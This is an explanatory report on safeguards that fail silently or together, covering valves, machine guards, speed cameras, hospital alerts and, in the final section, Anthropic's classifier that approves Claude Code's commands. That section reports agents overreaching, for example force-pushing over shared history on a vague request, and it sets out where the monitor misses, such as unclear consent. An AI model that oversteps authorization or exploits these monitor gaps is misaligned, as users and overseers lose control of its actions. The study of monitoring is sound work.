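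*Simulator Data Analysis to Inform Digitalized Environment Impacts on Human Reliability* (Park, Boring and Ulrich, 2024) reports results from 165 training sessions with licensed Korean nuclear operators in a full-scale copy of their control room. The operators made one error in 1,387 checks of alarms. They made errors in 1.3 per cent of simple actions, such as closing a valve, and in 5.2 per cent of tasks that required continuous control, such as cooling the reactor. Only 12 cases involved diagnosis, the step that the 1983 estimate concerns. The operators made no errors in those cases, but so small a sample is compatible with a true error rate as high as 22 per cent.

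Even with colleagues to help and rechecking, operators and their teams corrected only 15 of the 27 errors they made while gathering information.

Operators also probably perform better in simulator sessions than on ordinary shifts. Trainees know that something is about to go wrong, so they have little reason to become complacent or assume an alarm is false. Neither the drills nor the simulators measure how an operator responds to a real alarm at four in the morning after a week of false alarms.

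### Valves that would not have closed

Field data provide firmer evidence about automatic trips, and they show worse performance than the design standards suggest. Hauge, Hoem and colleagues (2015), in *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems*, reviewed about 12,000 maintenance notifications from six oil and gas installations for the Norwegian research institute SINTEF. They counted dangerous undetected faults, which technicians usually find during a test.

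The table gives their counts and estimates of beta, the share of faults that affect several devices at once. The fault rates are calculated from their counts and operating hours. The failure probabilities are calculated with the formula λT/2, assuming a yearly test.

| Equipment | Dangerous undetected faults | Faults per million hours | Probability of failure on demand | Beta assumed earlier | Beta from the field |
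|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shutdown valves | 279 | 11.1 | 4.8% | 5% | 12% |
| Blowdown valves, which release pressure | 73 | 10.4 | 4.6% | 5% | 12% |
| Fire dampers | 44 | 2.8 | 1.2% | 5% | 20% |
| Pressure safety valves | 148 | 2.0 | 0.9% | 5% | 11% |
| Gas detectors | 74 | 1.1 | 0.5% | 7% | 15% |
| Fire detectors | 65 | 0.3 | 0.15% | 7% | 15% |
| Sensors for level, pressure, temperature and flow | 112 | 1.8 | 0.8% | 6% | 15% |

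At these rates, a simple trip with one sensor and one shutdown valve would fail on about one demand in 18, which is only modestly better than the operator's one in ten. This figure counts valves that closed too slowly as failures. They made up more than half of the valve faults, and slow closing may be good enough in some emergencies. Still, plants need spare devices and frequent tests to make an automatic trip highly reliable, because automation alone is not enough.

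Shared faults limit how much spare devices help. A pair of these shutdown valves would fail on about one demand in 190 with the beta of 5 per cent that engineers had assumed, and on about one in 120 with a beta of 12 per cent. The earlier values came mostly from expert judgement and the nuclear industry. The new ones also involve judgement. Different formulas gave values from 10 to 24 per cent for shutdown valves, and Hauge and colleagues chose 20 per cent for fire dampers although their preferred formula gave 37.

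People introduced many of the shared faults. In one case, 11 valves that open when they lose power had been installed where valves that close were needed. Another 19 valves closed too slowly because their hydraulic connections were badly designed. Six fire dampers on the same air inlet failed a test and failed again two years later, without anyone investigating further. Staff often had not recognised such groups of failures as shared faults and had recorded each device's failure separately.

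The hypothesis that machines fail together is therefore only partly right for valves. Of the 279 faults in shutdown valves, 68 belonged to shared events, so about three-quarters affected only one valve. Estimates of beta for shutdown valves also ranged from 5 per cent at one installation to 40 per cent at another, so the average may be badly wrong for a particular plant.

### Workers who switch the safeguard off

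Even a safeguard with no faults gives no protection if someone has disabled it. Many factory machines have a guard with a switch that stops the machine when the guard opens. A worker can defeat the switch by fixing a spare key in it, so the machine keeps running with the guard open.

German accident insurers investigated how often workers bypass machine safeguards. *Bypassing and Defeating Protective Devices of Machines* (Lüken, Paridon and Windemuth, 2006) draws on 940 questionnaires from safety experts, who estimated that workers in metalworking had permanently bypassed 14 per cent of protective devices and temporarily bypassed another 23 per cent. Inspectors also examined 202 cases. Workers often bypassed a device because it hid the part of the process they needed to watch, or because they could work faster without it. On some machines, certain tasks were impossible with the safeguard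 working. Operators rated the danger much lower than inspectors did.

It is unclear whether people now defeat safeguards less often. In the insurers' later survey, which ran from 2020 to 2022, 839 respondents, mostly safety professionals, estimated that people had defeated safeguards on 27.2 per cent of machines, including 10 per cent permanently, according to DGUV's *Current figures on the defeating of safeguards* (2024). This appears to be an improvement, but the later survey counted machines in many industries, while the earlier one counted devices in metalworking. In the wood and metal industries alone, the later figure was 39.6 per cent. Both surveys also relied on estimates, not inspections of a random sample of machines.

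Troubleshooting was the most common occasion, named by 63 per cent of respondents, followed by setting up the machine and repairing it. These tasks often require a worker to see the moving parts. The parts are dangerous whatever the reason for opening the guard, so the safeguard is not strictly giving a false alarm, but it has the same effect on the worker because it stops a job that has to be done. KANBrief's *Machine safety* (2012) also traces much of the problem to machines that lack a safe way to do setup and troubleshooting.

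*Why CNC machine operatives defeat guard interlocks* reports that operators of computer-controlled machine tools often thought certain guards existed to protect the manufacturer from legal claims.

Half of DGUV's respondents said that a superior had known about a defeated safeguard. Where managers tolerated the practice, people had defeated safeguards on 33 per cent of machines, compared with 23 per cent elsewhere. In those workplaces, 37 per cent of respondents knew of a resulting accident, compared with 18 per cent elsewhere. Companies that tolerate the practice may also be careless in other ways, so tolerance may not fully explain these differences. More than a fifth of respondents had seen the manufacturer's own staff defeat a safeguard.

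A permanent bypass is a silent failure that people create. The next worker on the machine may not know that the guard no longer stops it. Bypassing can also be a common-cause failure across a workshop if everyone learns the same trick from the same supervisor. A reliability calculation based on sensor and valve faults omits these bypasses.

Hospital staff also sometimes disable monitors that sound too often. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults*, a 2026 review, found mostly negative effects of alerts in 30 of 48 studies, and in some of them staff had deliberately disabled the alarms. False alarms were a direct reason why staff disabled the monitors in these cases, which is harder to show in the factory surveys.

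### Dangers that raised no alarm

The nurses in San Francisco started from alarms, so they could not count the dangerous rhythms that the monitors missed. To find those, someone would have had to read 48,173 hours of heart traces. Some of the misses would have occurred because the monitor's software suspends all rhythm detection when the signal stays too noisy. Prescribing logs have the same gap, since a dangerous order that matches no rule looks like any other order. When an alert stops firing, the log appears to show fewer problems.

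Hospitals can measure these misses with a test run by the Leapfrog Group, an American organisation that rates hospitals. Staff enter dangerous prescriptions for invented patients and record which ones the software flags. David Classen and colleagues reported in 2020 that the average hospital's software had caught 54 per cent of these orders in 2009 and 66 per cent in 2018. The software did best on basic checks, such as those for allergies, and caught fewer than half of the orders that had to be checked against information such as a patient's laboratory results.

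Suppose software checks 100 harmful orders and flags 66, and doctors wrongly override half of those warnings. Then 33 orders go through because a doctor dismissed the warning, and 34 because the software gave no warning. An override log would contain only the first group, so a hospital that relied on it would blame its doctors for the whole problem.

Proof tests do the same job in a plant, but only for the conditions they reproduce. At one installation that Hauge and colleagues studied, oxidised gaskets and defective springs kept the emergency valves on the riser pipes from closing at low pressure, one of the situations they were meant for. The valves still closed properly at normal pressure, so a test at that pressure would not have revealed the fault.

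## Investigations of faults that went unnoticed

For at least four years, speed cameras on some English motorways recorded drivers as speeding when they were within the limit, and the company that ran the roads did not know. Routine tests, like those on the Norwegian valves, find only the faults that someone thought to test for. People usually discover the rest through a complaint, an accident or luck, and investigators then have to work out how long the faults lasted and why nobody noticed.

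### Cameras that lagged behind their signs

Parts of England's motorway network have variable speed limits, displayed on overhead signs, which are lowered when traffic builds up and raised when the road clears. National Highways, the government-owned company that runs these roads, enforced the limits with a camera called HADECS3X, which applies the limit on display.

The fault dates from an upgrade that began in 2019. According to the trade magazine Highways, the upgrade involved the cameras, their software and the police systems that process the results. It was linked to a plan to catch people who drive in closed lanes. The pandemic delayed the work because engineers could not physically test some of the systems.

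After the upgrade, cameras were sometimes late to apply a new limit shown on the sign. Highways News' *National Highways admits to thousands of drivers being incorrectly fined for speeding* puts the delay at around ten seconds. If a sign changes from 40 to 60 mph and a driver speeds up to 55 before the camera updates, the camera records her as 15 mph over the limit.

According to Irwin Mitchell's *Camera Says Yes, Computer Says No!* (2025), a law firm's commentary, the system was supposed to prevent this by keeping cameras inactive for a ten-second grace period after a limit changes, but the problem lay in this grace period. Cameras could also catch drivers unfairly when a limit fell. The transport minister Simon Lightwood, in *Speed enforcement on the Strategic Road Network*, told Parliament that some drivers had not had enough time to respond to a new limit.

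### What an error rate of 0.04 per cent concealed

National Highways' *Fix being rolled out after variable speed camera anomaly* (2025) reports about 2,650 wrong activations since 2021, or fewer than two a day, among more than 6 million on the affected roads, an error rate of about 0.04 per cent. The company was still checking records back to 2019, so the total could rise. Lord Hendy told the House of Lords that not every activation led to a penalty (Parallel Parliament, 2026), so the number of drivers harmed is lower.

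The average error rate doesn't show the risk to a particular driver, because all the errors happened in the few seconds after a limit changed. If one activation in 1,000 fell within those seconds, or 6,000 in total, the 2,650 errors would be 44 per cent of them. The fault would have had no effect on the other 5,994,000. A driver who promptly sped up to a new, higher limit in front of a lagging camera was almost certain to be recorded as speeding.

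The errors were also spread thinly, because the fault affected 154 cameras in 22 police areas. If they were spread evenly, each camera made one about every three months, and each police force received about two a month among nearly 5,000 activations. No force would have seen enough of them to suspect a pattern.

A random audit would probably have missed the fault too. A sample of 1,000 activations would have had only a 36 per cent chance of including any errors, and a single error might have looked like a one-off. An auditor would have had to examine about 6,800 activations for a 95 per cent chance of finding at least one error. Checking only activations just after a limit change would have required far fewer, but the auditor would first have had to suspect that limit changes were the problem.

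The existing checks tested for other faults. Avon and Somerset Police's *M4/M5 Smart HADECS3X Speed* lists calibration certificates for cameras on two motorways from 2021/22 to 2025/26, when the fault was active. A camera can measure a car's speed correctly and still compare it with the wrong limit, so testing only the speed measurement would not have revealed the lag.

The cameras also had built-in safeguards. When a driver reported that a camera on the M3 had flashed at 35 mph under a 40 mph sign, and a week later at 57 mph under a 60 mph sign, National Highways replied that a camera could not activate if there was a critical fault, for example in the sign. But investigators later found a lag between the sign and the camera, which could occur even when both were working normally.

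The police also examine the evidence before deciding whether to prosecute, according to the government's guidance page *National Highways variable speed camera anomaly*. But an officer who was given an accurate speed and the same out-of-date limit that the camera used would have had little reason to doubt either, and would then have made the same mistake.

Some drivers may have noticed the problem years earlier. In National Highways' *Speed camera flashing at advertised speed* (2021), an anonymous driver reported in October 2021 that a camera on the M4 had flashed at 60 mph when every sign showed 60, and wondered whether the cameras were "not in sync with the signs". Nobody has shown that this report or the one from the M3 had the same cause, and a camera may flash at a different car. Still, collecting such reports would have given engineers a reason to compare the camera records with the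 sign records.

### Nine months from the first report to the halt

Avon and Somerset Police raised a single case with National Highways in January 2025, according to Auto Express' *Thousands of drivers wrongly fined in major UK speed camera malfunction*. National Highways at first thought the problem affected only one place on the M5. It told the Department for Transport about the problem on 10 September, after a driver had challenged a speeding offence, and told ministers on 13 October that the fault was national. Four days later it had its supplier stop sending variable-limit data to the police. If errors continued at their average rate, the cameras made about 400 more errors between the police report in January and the halt in October.

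The government asked Tracey Westall, a non-executive director of the department, to investigate. Her review, published in November 2026, identifies ten missed opportunities to bring the problem under control between the first report and the public announcement in December 2025. *Cover-up, spin and defensiveness do not breed confidence* (Ames, 2026) quotes the review's list of failings, which include limited use of data, wrong assumptions about the cause and scale, "voices not heard" and a limited understanding of the technology. The review also found that senior leaders were too slow to take charge.

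The assumption that the fault was limited to one camera probably did the most harm. These cameras had all received the same upgrade, so an unexplained error at one site was a reason to check the others. People naturally suspect only the device that misbehaves, which is usually right when the fault is something like a worn valve.

National Highways could have made that check much earlier. It later counted errors back to 2021, so the necessary records must have survived, and the remedy it announced in December 2025 was also a check of the data. Routinely comparing the times when each sign changed with the limits each camera applied might have exposed the fault in its first months.

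Because the fault stayed hidden for so long, the authorities also had to abandon many correct cases. The National Police Chiefs' Council told the affected forces to cancel all prosecutions in progress, including those the fault had not affected. According to Irwin Mitchell, more than 36,000 drivers had their speed awareness courses cancelled, about 14 for every wrong activation. Most of those drivers had presumably been speeding, so a fault that caused false alarms led to a much larger number of misses.

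Repairs took longer than the government expected. In December 2025 ministers said the Home Office had approved a solution. Ten months later the roads minister, Justin Madders, told Parliament that the solution was still "undergoing thorough testing" (Ames, 2026, *Speed camera go-slow continues*).

In November 2026, Madders announced that testing had found a possible second fault from the same upgrade. The Home Office then revoked the camera system's type approval, which had let the police use it for enforcement. National Highways said it was ending its contract with the supplier, Verra Mobility, to use the cameras for enforcement. The decision made the cameras unusable for catching speeding drivers, according to *154 speed cameras deactivated after drivers are wrongly fined* (Jervis, 2026).

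The cameras may also have missed some speeding drivers. *UK Dismantles Errant Speed Cameras After Issuing Over 2,600 Bogus Tickets*, Agent009's summary of Jervis's article, mentions a programmed delay of 17.33 seconds between signs and cameras, during which people could have kept speeding after the limit fell. Drivers who benefited from the delay had no reason to report it.

Drawing on the state auditor's work, Cunningham (2026), in *C&AG*, reports that defects in two fixed cameras in Ireland invalidated more than 2,700 speeding offences. This is over 1,350 offences per camera, compared with about 17 wrong activations per camera in England. The figures are not strictly comparable, because the Irish total may include drivers who really were speeding. But they show that the number of affected devices is a poor measure of how serious a fault is.

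### A reminder that faded away

A driver can complain about an undeserved ticket, but a doctor usually doesn't know when a warning is missing. *Analysis of clinical decision support system malfunctions*, a 2016 paper by Adam Wright and colleagues, describes such a case at Brigham and Women's Hospital in Boston.

Amiodarone, a drug for irregular heartbeats, can damage the thyroid. The hospital's software reminded doctors to order a thyroid test for patients who had taken the drug for at least a year and had not been tested recently. In November 2009, the drug's internal code changed from 40 to 7099. Nobody updated the reminder, which still checked only for code 40.

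Patients whose records contained the old code still triggered the reminder, but patients who started the drug later did not. The number of reminders therefore fell slowly, as the first group shrank and the second grew. The fault lasted for years, until one of the researchers happened to be demonstrating the software and an expected reminder did not appear.

The case combines sudden failure with drift, because the rule became wrong on the day the code changed but the number of reminders declined gradually. Suppose a reminder appears 100 times a week and the number then falls by 1 per cent each week. Chance alone makes the weekly count vary by about ten, so nobody would notice a fall of one. After a year, however, the count would be about 59. Someone who compared each week with the week before would probably miss the fault, but would easily see it by comparing with the same week a year earlier.

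Nobody could have expected doctors to notice either. Each doctor sees only a few patients on amiodarone, and can't tell from a missing reminder whether the software has failed or the patient doesn't need a test. Doctors who relied on the software may also have forgotten the test, much as Skitka's students overlooked events that their aid failed to report.

Wright and colleagues found three other malfunctions at the hospital. An accidental edit to a rule about testing children for lead stopped the alert. A software upgrade produced a large number of false alerts, and a fault in an outside database led the software to recommend drugs such as aspirin to patients who were already taking such a drug. In two of the four cases, including the thyroid reminder, the hospital's own rule had not changed. Its accuracy depended on data that other people maintained, and they may not have known the rule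 existed.

### A stuck gauge and a missing padlock

Nobody discovered the faults at the Buncefield fuel depot, north of London, until the depot exploded. On the night of 10 December 2005, a pipeline was filling a large tank with petrol. At about three in the morning, when the tank was roughly two-thirds full, its level gauge stuck. Petrol kept flowing in, but the control room screen showed a steady level.

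The tank's ordinary alarms could not detect the overfilling because they depended on the same gauge. A separate switch near the top should have sounded an alarm and stopped the flow when the petrol reached it, but it did neither. The tank overflowed for more than 20 minutes, and a cloud of vapour spread across the site and ignited just after six o'clock. The explosion injured more than 40 people but killed nobody, partly because it happened early on a Sunday.

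British regulators explained both failures in their 2011 report, *Buncefield*. The people who used the gauge knew well that it was faulty. It had stuck 14 times since the tank returned to service at the end of August, or about once a week. Sometimes staff freed it by raising it to its highest position and letting it settle again, and sometimes it freed itself. Staff did not always log the fault, and the contractor who came to repair it never found the cause. Each fix removed the symptom and made the next occurrence seem routine.

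The switch's fault was invisible. Staff tested the switch with a lever, which had to be padlocked in the right position afterwards for the switch to work. The installers did not understand this and left the padlock off because they thought it was there to prevent tampering. A proof test in which the switch responded could therefore leave it unable to respond to petrol.

The depot had followed the usual advice to use two different kinds of device, a continuous gauge and a simple switch, which are unlikely to break for the same mechanical reason. But the same contractor had installed the switch and maintained the gauge, and the depot's managers were responsible for both. Using different technologies did not protect the depot from poor maintenance and weak supervision, which affected every device.

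The two faults were also far more dangerous together than either was alone. A working switch would have interrupted the delivery despite the stuck gauge, and if the gauge had worked, the staff or its alarms could have stopped the flow before anyone needed the switch. Because the gauge stuck about once a week, the depot often relied on the switch more than its managers realised.

### A train that disappeared

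On the Washington Metro, the equipment did produce a warning, but it went unnoticed among thousands of others. During rush hour on 22 June 2009, a train ran into the back of another that had stopped near Fort Totten station, killing nine people, including the driver of the moving train. The US National Transportation Safety Board published its investigation in 2010.

The Metro detected trains by sending an electrical signal along each section of track. When a train entered a section, its wheels connected the two rails and stopped the signal from reaching the receiver. The equipment then registered the section as occupied and signaled any train behind to slow down or stop. The design is meant to fail safely, because a broken wire also stops the signal and makes the section appear occupied.

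At Fort Totten, the equipment failed in a way that the design did not allow for. The transmitter's electronics produced a stray signal that reached the receiver without passing along the rails. The receiver could not distinguish this from the real signal, so the section of track appeared empty even with a train in it, and the system allowed the following train to keep moving.

The circuit had been missing trains for five days, since workers replaced one of its parts. It failed to detect most of the trains that crossed the section in that time, but they kept moving and were detected again in the next section. The struck train had been travelling slowly and stopped with its whole length inside the faulty section. Hundreds of trains had crossed safely before then, which gave no indication of how dangerous the fault was.

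The control centre's computers raised an alarm when a train seemed to vanish from one section and reappear in another. But they routinely raised so many track circuit alarms that controllers no longer treated them as urgent. The hospital monitors in San Francisco had the same problem.

The Metro had also had a warning four years earlier, in 2005, when a similar loss of detection nearly caused collisions near Rosslyn station. Engineers then developed a better test for track circuits. The Safety Board found that this test would have revealed the fault at Fort Totten, but that the Metro had not used it routinely across the network.

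### Sepsis alerts during the pandemic

A safeguard can also become less accurate without being changed. Hundreds of American hospitals used a model from the software company Epic to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The model calculated a risk score from each patient's records, and hospitals could alert staff when the score passed a threshold.

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals Before and During the COVID-19 Pandemic* (2021), Andrew Wong and colleagues compared the sepsis model's alerts in the three weeks before and the three weeks after each hospital cancelled planned operations in the spring of 2020. The number of patients fell by 35 per cent, but the number of alerts rose by 43 per cent. The share of patients who triggered an alert on a given day rose from 9 to 21 per cent.

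Some of these extra alerts may have been correct. Patients who would have come in for planned operations stayed at home, and those still in hospital were sicker. Severe COVID-19 can itself cause sepsis. Without a separate diagnosis for each patient, the number of alerts can't show how many were false. Even so, staff had to deal with the extra alerts at an extremely busy time, and the University of Michigan's hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020.

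The hospital noticed this change within weeks because it produced more alerts, whereas the loss of the thyroid reminders went unnoticed for years. The sepsis model also had a less noticeable weakness, unrelated to the pandemic. In a separate 2021 study, *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients*, researchers at Michigan tested the model on more than 38,000 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019. The model missed 67 per cent of patients with sepsis, although it raised alerts for 18 per cent of all patients.

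Hospitals had been using the model for years before outsiders published these results. Staff could see the false alarms, but to find the missed cases, researchers had to identify every case of sepsis independently and check whether the model had flagged it. Nurses and doctors who recognised sepsis themselves would have treated the patient, and they had no particular reason to report that the software had not flagged the case.

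Epic released a new version in 2022 and recommended that each hospital train it on its own patients before use. This should help where patients differ between hospitals. It may also make errors less similar across hospitals, since they no longer all use the same model. But the model can still become inaccurate if a hospital's patients change after training, and each hospital now has its own version to monitor. Test results from one hospital are also weaker evidence of how the model performs at another.

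### One wrong image and 215 appeals

Meta's software keeps banks of images that people have judged to break its rules, and automatically removes posts that match them. This spares moderators from judging the same image thousands of times, but one mistaken entry can remove a lawful image wherever it appears.

The Oversight Board, an independent body that reviews Meta's moderation decisions, described such a mistake in its 2022 decision *Colombian police cartoon*. A Facebook user in Colombia posted a cartoon of police officers beating someone with batons. The cartoon was a political protest and broke none of Meta's rules. Sixteen months later, in January 2022, the software removed the post because someone had wrongly added the cartoon to a bank of banned images.

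Another 215 users appealed against the removal of the same cartoon, and 98 per cent of their appeals succeeded. Meta still left the cartoon in the bank until the case reached the Board, so the software could go on removing copies that reviewers had repeatedly found acceptable.

Each reviewer who restored a post corrected one removal, but no procedure used those corrections to find the faulty entry. On YouTube, about a quarter of appeals succeeded in early 2020. The success rate for this one image was 98 per cent, so far higher that even a simple rule, such as checking any entry after five successful appeals, would have found the mistake. The Board recommended that Meta reassess images in its banks when many users successfully appeal.

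The same thing happened with the English cameras, where National Highways treated the first case as a local problem. An appeals process that considers each complaint separately can treat everyone who complains fairly without fixing the fault that caused the complaints.

### Tickets without drivers

People can also produce errors that pass for normal work for years. Connecticut requires its police to record the race of drivers they stop, and researchers use the records to look for discrimination. In 2022, Hearst Connecticut Media, a newspaper group, reported that four state troopers had invented tickets to appear more productive. The state police had investigated the four in 2018, but few people outside the force knew.

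The Connecticut Racial Profiling Prohibition Project, which analyses traffic stops for the state, then audited records from 2014 to 2021. It compared the tickets that troopers had reported to the racial profiling database with those that reached the courts, since a genuine ticket should appear in both. In 2023, the project concluded that at least 25,966 reported tickets were probably false, and that as many as 58,553 could be.

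The suspect records were more likely than genuine ones to describe the driver as white. They would therefore have inflated the recorded share of stopped drivers who were white, and could have hidden some of the racial disparity that the database was meant to reveal.

Deirdre Daly, a former federal prosecutor who led a second inquiry at the state governor's request, reported in February 2024 that most of the discrepancies were not deliberate. Many came from careless or mistaken record-keeping, and she found evidence of possible deliberate falsification by only a small number of troopers. The audit's method could identify disagreements between two databases but could not establish what caused them.

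The revised finding makes the case more relevant to correlated failure. If many officers made similar recording mistakes under the same procedures, and supervisors did little checking, their errors had a common cause, whereas dishonesty by a few officers would be a problem with those individuals.

It also took about as long to discover as the machine faults. Supervisors saw plausible numbers of tickets, and the drivers named on the false ones did not exist, so they could not complain. As with the English cameras and signs, the evidence lay in two sets of records that nobody had systematically compared.

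### Looking for faults that nobody has reported

Investigators can only examine faults that somebody has found, and they choose those that did serious harm or embarrassed someone powerful. Their cases therefore show how a fault can go unnoticed, but not how often faults occur or whether machines have more of them than people do. The selection may even make machines look worse by comparison, because National Highways could review four years of errors using stored data, but no similar record exists of what a police officer overlooked or misunderstood at the roadside.

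Wright and colleagues surveyed chief medical information officers, the doctors in charge of hospital software, about malfunctions in their alerts. Of those who replied, 93 per cent had experienced at least one, and two-thirds had them at least once a year. These figures give only a rough idea of how common such faults are, because the survey was small. People who had seen a malfunction may also have been more likely to answer, which would raise the figures, but they could report only the malfunctions they knew about, which would lower them.

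A better method is to examine every rule, whether or not anyone has complained about it. Steven Kassakian and colleagues did this at Oregon Health & Science University and reported the results in a 2017 paper, *Clinical decisions support malfunctions in a commercial electronic health record*. They plotted how often each of 226 alerts had appeared over five years, a total of 8,300 months of records, and looked for unexplained changes.

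The researchers found 21 suspicious changes. Four were real malfunctions, eight had innocent explanations, and they could not classify the other nine. All four malfunctions came from mistakes in how people had managed the rules and their data. In one, nobody had switched on a seasonal alert, and in another, someone had added and removed a drug code by accident.

At that rate, a hospital with 226 active alerts would have a confirmed malfunction about every nine months, or about every three months if all nine unclassified changes were also malfunctions. This fits the survey, in which most of the officers reported malfunctions at least once a year. However, the rate is based on only four confirmed cases at a single institution.

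Kassakian and colleagues also tested whether statistical software could search for the anomalies. It worked on only 68 per cent of the alerts, and detected 95 per cent of the anomalies in those. But only 29 per cent of its warnings were correct, so hospital staff would have to investigate about three or four warnings to find each real anomaly. That may be reasonable if there are few warnings, but staff at a large hospital with thousands of rules could end up ignoring these warnings too.

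Watching for changes cannot reveal a rule that has been wrong since its first day, because the rule's record stays steady. To find that kind of fault, a hospital needs to test the rule on cases with known answers, such as the Leapfrog Group's invented patients.

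## A direct test with people and a classifier approving an AI agent's commands

In 2026 the AI company Anthropic compared people with an overseer model by planting one dangerous command in each of 1,053 coding sessions, so the correct answers were known. The people and the model judged the same commands, which is rare in comparisons of human and automated enforcers.

### How a classifier replaces the permission prompt

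A coding agent is an AI system that writes software by editing files and running commands on a user's computer. It can also delete the wrong files or publish a password. Anthropic's agent, Claude Code, originally guarded against this with permission prompts. Before most actions that would change something, it showed the user the action and waited for them to approve or refuse it.

Users can face dozens or hundreds of these prompts a day, most of them for routine commands. As a result, people stop paying close attention to what they approve, which Anthropic calls "approval fatigue". This resembles alarm fatigue in hospitals, except that the habitual response to a permission prompt is to click "approve", which lets the action through.

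Auto mode replaces the person with a classifier, which is a version of Anthropic's Claude model. *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, published by Anthropic in March 2026, describes which actions the classifier checks. Actions that only read files go ahead unchecked. So do edits inside the project folder, because programmers can review and undo them later. Most other actions, including commands that could delete data or contact another computer, go to the classifier.

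The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the results of earlier commands. Anthropic removes the explanations so that a persuasive but wrong justification can't influence the verdict. But with only this input, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked up or invented the number of a job it wants to cancel.

If the classifier blocks an action, the agent usually tries a safer way to do the task. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user. According to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*, auto mode is the starting mode in recent versions of Claude Code, both in a terminal and in the code editor VS Code.

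### One dangerous command in each session

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes an experiment in which a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid professional testers for what they knew only as a coding study. The testers worked in a purpose-built environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on which behaviour. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Approving it did no harm, because only the displayed text had changed.

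The testers refused 143 of the 1,053 dangerous commands (13.6 per cent), while auto mode blocked 937 of them (89 per cent).

People also did worse as prompts accumulated, catching about 17 per cent of dangerous commands early in a session but only about 5 per cent after 50 or more prompts. The classifier's rate stayed flat. The decline in people's performance resembles the loss of vigilance in laboratory monitoring tasks. But each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late rates come from different people. Testers who clicked through prompts quickly may have been more likely to reach the fiftieth, which would make the decline look steeper than it was for any one person.

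Fatigue explains only a small part of the result. If the testers had kept up their early catch rate of 17 per cent, they would have caught about 179 dangerous commands instead of 143. Even when they had seen few prompts, they missed more than four in five. The testers may have learned long before the study that these prompts rarely matter.

### What the person adds

Anthropic also reports that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person approved, and that people refused six that auto mode allowed. The remaining figures in the table come from subtraction.

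| | Classifier blocked | Classifier allowed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person refused | 137 | 6 | 143 |
| Person approved | 800 | 110 | 910 |
| Total | 937 | 116 | 1,053 |

People missed 86.4 per cent of all the commands. If their errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have missed the same share of the 116 commands the classifier missed, or about 100. They missed 110. By the formula for two checkers, the correlation between people's errors and the classifier's is about 0.09.

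Although small, that correlation could not have been much higher. People missed so many commands that it would have been only 0.14 even if they had missed all 116 that the classifier allowed. The detection rates are easier to interpret. People caught 14.6 per cent of the commands that the classifier blocked and 5.2 per cent of those it allowed, so the commands that the classifier missed also seem to have been harder for people to catch. A gap this large would seldom arise by chance if the 1,053 cases were independent. But Anthropic does not state how many different commands it used, and if there were only a few, one or two unusual ones could account for the gap.

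If either checker could block a command, adding the person to the classifier would reduce misses from 116 to 110, or from 11.0 to 10.4 per cent. Adding the classifier to the person would reduce them from 910 to 110. The person adds so little mainly because they catch so few dangerous commands. A careful reviewer who caught 80 per cent of them, independently of the classifier, would reduce the classifier's misses from 116 to about 23.

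The outcome also depends on whether people can overrule the classifier. If they could, and decided as they did in the experiment, they would let through 800 of the 937 commands it blocked. A person who knew that the classifier had blocked a command would probably check it more carefully, but the experiment didn't test this.

### Two stages and two kinds of error

Every planted command was dangerous, so the experiment measured only misses. A classifier that blocked everything would have scored 100 per cent. The evidence on false alarms comes from Anthropic's March article, for which the company tested an earlier version of the classifier on 10,000 ordinary actions from its employees' work. Anthropic also tested it on 52 real cases of overreach, in which the agent was trying to help but did something dangerous that the user had not authorised.

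The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and errs towards blocking. If it flags an action, the same model examines the same information again, with instructions to reason carefully before deciding.

| | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| False alarms among 10,000 ordinary actions | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Misses among 52 overreaching actions | 6.6% | 17% |

Auto mode blocks an action only if both stages flag it, much as some automatic shutdown systems in industrial plants act only when two sensors agree. The second stage therefore can't catch anything the first missed. It cleared about 95 per cent of the first stage's false alarms, but also about 11 per cent of the overreaching actions that the first stage had correctly flagged.

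Whether this is a good trade depends on how often actions overreach. Suppose the classifier checks 100,000 actions and 100 of them overreach. The first stage alone would stop 93 of these but also block about 8,500 harmless actions, so only about one block in 90 would be justified. With both stages, the classifier would stop 83 and block about 400 harmless actions, so about one block in six would be justified.

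A false alarm in auto mode does less harm than one in a hospital, because the agent receives it, tries again and does not tire of alarms. But after 20 blocks, auto mode goes back to asking the user to approve commands. At a false alarm rate of 8.5 per cent, an agent would reach that limit through false alarms alone after a few hundred checked commands.

The 17 per cent miss rate is uncertain because it represents about nine of only 52 actions. The true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9 to 30 per cent, a range that includes August's 11 per cent. The sample also leaves out overreaching actions that nobody noticed, because it came from sessions in which an employee had refused the action or someone had flagged it afterwards.

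### When the user's consent is unclear

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but misjudged whether the user had consented to it. For example, a user asks the agent to "clean up the PR" (a set of proposed changes to a program), and the agent decides to force-push, which overwrites the project's shared history. The classifier recognises that force-pushing is destructive, but treats the request as permission for it. In other cases, the user had approved a similar action earlier, and the classifier treated that as approval for the new one. Anthropic tried rewording the classifier's instructions and found no change that did more good than harm.

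Tests with deliberately vague requests have produced much higher miss rates. In *Explicit Authorization Scope Improves LLM-Based Permission Checking in Coding Agents*, Yang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) gave three coding agents 128 tasks, such as deleting old files or cancelling stale jobs, often without saying exactly which ones. Claude Code's classifier allowed 13 of the 24 actions that went beyond what the user was supposed to have authorised, and blocked 19 of the 52 that stayed within it. When the researchers submitted the same 24 actions twice more, it allowed 10 and then 16. Some of its errors are therefore partly random, and a single test gives only a rough estimate of its miss rate.

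Most of these errors came from missing information rather than faulty reasoning. Across the three products, 132 of the 143 unauthorised actions broke a rule that appeared neither in the request nor in anything the agent had read, such as a rule to delete only the user's own files. When Yang and colleagues added the missing rule to the request, Claude Code's miss rate on the same actions fell from 67 to 8 per cent, and its false alarm rate fell from 42 to 2 per cent.

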